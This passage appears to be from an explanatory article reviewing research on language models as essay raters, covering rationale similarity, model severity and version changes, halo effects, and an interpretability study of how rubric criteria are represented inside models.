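The researchers then measured how similar each model's rationales were to those of one human rater, on a scale where 1 means identical. For Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the average similarity was 0.57 when its score matched the rater's and 0.62 when the scores differed by one point. For GPT-3.5, the figures were 0.46 and 0.54. With only 30 emails, these differences may be due to chance, but they are no evidence that a model is more likely to give the same score as the rater when its rationale is more similar to the rater's.

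This kind of similarity is also a crude measure. "The organisation is strong" and "the organisation is weak" use nearly the same words and would probably count as similar. Even a perfect match would show only that the model and the person gave the same justification, not that either justification explains the score.

### Severity, halo and new versions

In *LLM Judges as Raters*, Sunkavalli (2026) tested 12 models the way testing programmes check human raters, without considering the models' rationales. Sunkavalli pre-registered the study, fixing the hypotheses and analyses before data collection. The models scored 977 practice essays for Brazil's national secondary school exam on a scale from 0 to 1,000, and 11 of the models also scored 1,400 American school essays. Each model scored each of its essays at least three times.

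All 12 models had similar correlations with the human scores for the Brazilian essays, from 0.47 to 0.56, but they differed in severity. On average, Meta's Llama 3.3 scored essays 30 points above the human scores and Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored them 189 points below. Correlations don't measure severity, because subtracting 200 points from every score leaves a correlation unchanged.

Rationales can't reveal how severe a rater is either, because one model can give an essay 380 and list real faults while another gives it 600 and lists real strengths. Severity can be detected only by comparing the scores that several raters give the same essays.

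The comparison between models is more reliable than the comparison with people, because the human scores came from websites that correct practice essays, and little is known about who gave them. Each American essay had scores from two trained raters, whose averages differed by about 1% of the scale, while the most and least severe models differed by 15% to 33%. The range among 11 models would naturally be wider than the gap between two people, but a fairer measure of spread was still 8 to 15 times larger for the models.

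New versions of a model also changed the scores. These are the average changes on the same Brazilian essays:

| Change of model | Change in average score |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 to 4.5 | +45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 | −133 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 to 4.6 | −19 |
| Amazon Nova Lite to Nova 2 Lite | +125 |
| Llama 3.3 to Llama 4 Maverick | −71 |

A school that switched from Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 between two year groups would see scores fall by 133 points even if the students wrote equally well. Agreement with human raters also changed in four of the five cases, although Sunkavalli had predicted that it wouldn't. Adjusting for severity didn't reliably change the ranking of the models, contrary to another of Sunkavalli's predictions.

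Schools can partly correct for a model's severity by having people score a sample of essays and shifting the model's scores to match. Taking the human scores as correct, Nova Lite wrongly failed 56% of all the Brazilian essays at a pass mark of 600. Shifting its scores using 100 human-scored essays cut that to 10%, but it then wrongly passed 16%. Averaging repeated scores from one model made them more consistent but did not make them as accurate as human scores.

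The results are less clear for the halo effect, the tendency for a rater's general impression of an essay to influence the marks for separate qualities. The planned comparison suggested that models showed more of it than people, but the models and people had marked different essays. When the models later marked the same essays as the two human raters, on the same criteria, none showed more halo than the more affected human. Sunkavalli considers the question open. Asking for each mark in a separate request roughly halved the effect, which makes it an easy precaution for anyone who wants separate marks for grammar and argument.

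### Does the rubric control the score inside a model?

Huang, Wang and Hsieh (2026), in *Inside the Scorer*, looked for the criteria of a rubric inside 25 language models. The rubric came from BESTEP, an English test for college students in Taiwan, and had six criteria, including grammar, vocabulary and relevance. The main experiment had four steps:

1. Another model rewrote 26 good essays to make one quality worse, such as grammar. Two trained human raters identified the damaged quality correctly every time.
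2. The researchers recorded each scoring model's internal activity for the original and damaged essays. The average difference gave them a "direction" for grammar.
3. They added this direction to the model's activity while it scored an essay with damaged grammar, and measured the change in its score.
4. They repeated this with the direction for a different quality, such as vocabulary.

If the criteria worked separately, the grammar direction should raise the score of an essay with damaged grammar much more than the vocabulary direction does. But across all the tests, the matching direction raised the score by only 0.007 points more than a mismatched one, less than 2% of its effect. At the strongest setting, the matching direction raised scores by an average of 0.36 points on scales that went up to 5 or 6.

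The models contained information about separate criteria. On the two longer writing tasks, the researchers could distinguish the direction for grammar from the direction for vocabulary. They could also predict the human scores fairly well from the models' activity. But the models seemed to use one shared mechanism to score most of the rubric. Relevance of argument was an exception, because adding its direction had no detectable effect on the score.

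A rationale couldn't have revealed this, because a model can write a separate paragraph about each criterion even if the same internal control determines the score for all of them. Huang and colleagues didn't collect rationales, however, so they can't say how often rationales conflict with the way the model sets its scores.

The result may not apply to the models that schools use. These were fairly small base models, trained to predict text but not to follow instructions, and their scores typically had a correlation of only 0.41 with people's. The seven models that agreed best with people showed the same pattern, which makes weak scoring a less likely explanation. Damaging one quality of an essay may also have affected others, since a misspelled verb can look like a grammatical mistake. Human marks for different criteria tend to rise and fall together, so the models may have learned a halo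 effect from people.

Outsiders can't alter the internal activity of most commercial models, but they can alter the essays the models mark. They could add a few spelling mistakes to Anna's essay, leave its meaning clear, and ask for separate marks for spelling and argument. If the mark for argument fell repeatedly, spelling would be affecting a judgement that the rubric keeps separate from it, whatever rationale the model gave. The same test works for human raters, as long as different raters see the two versions.
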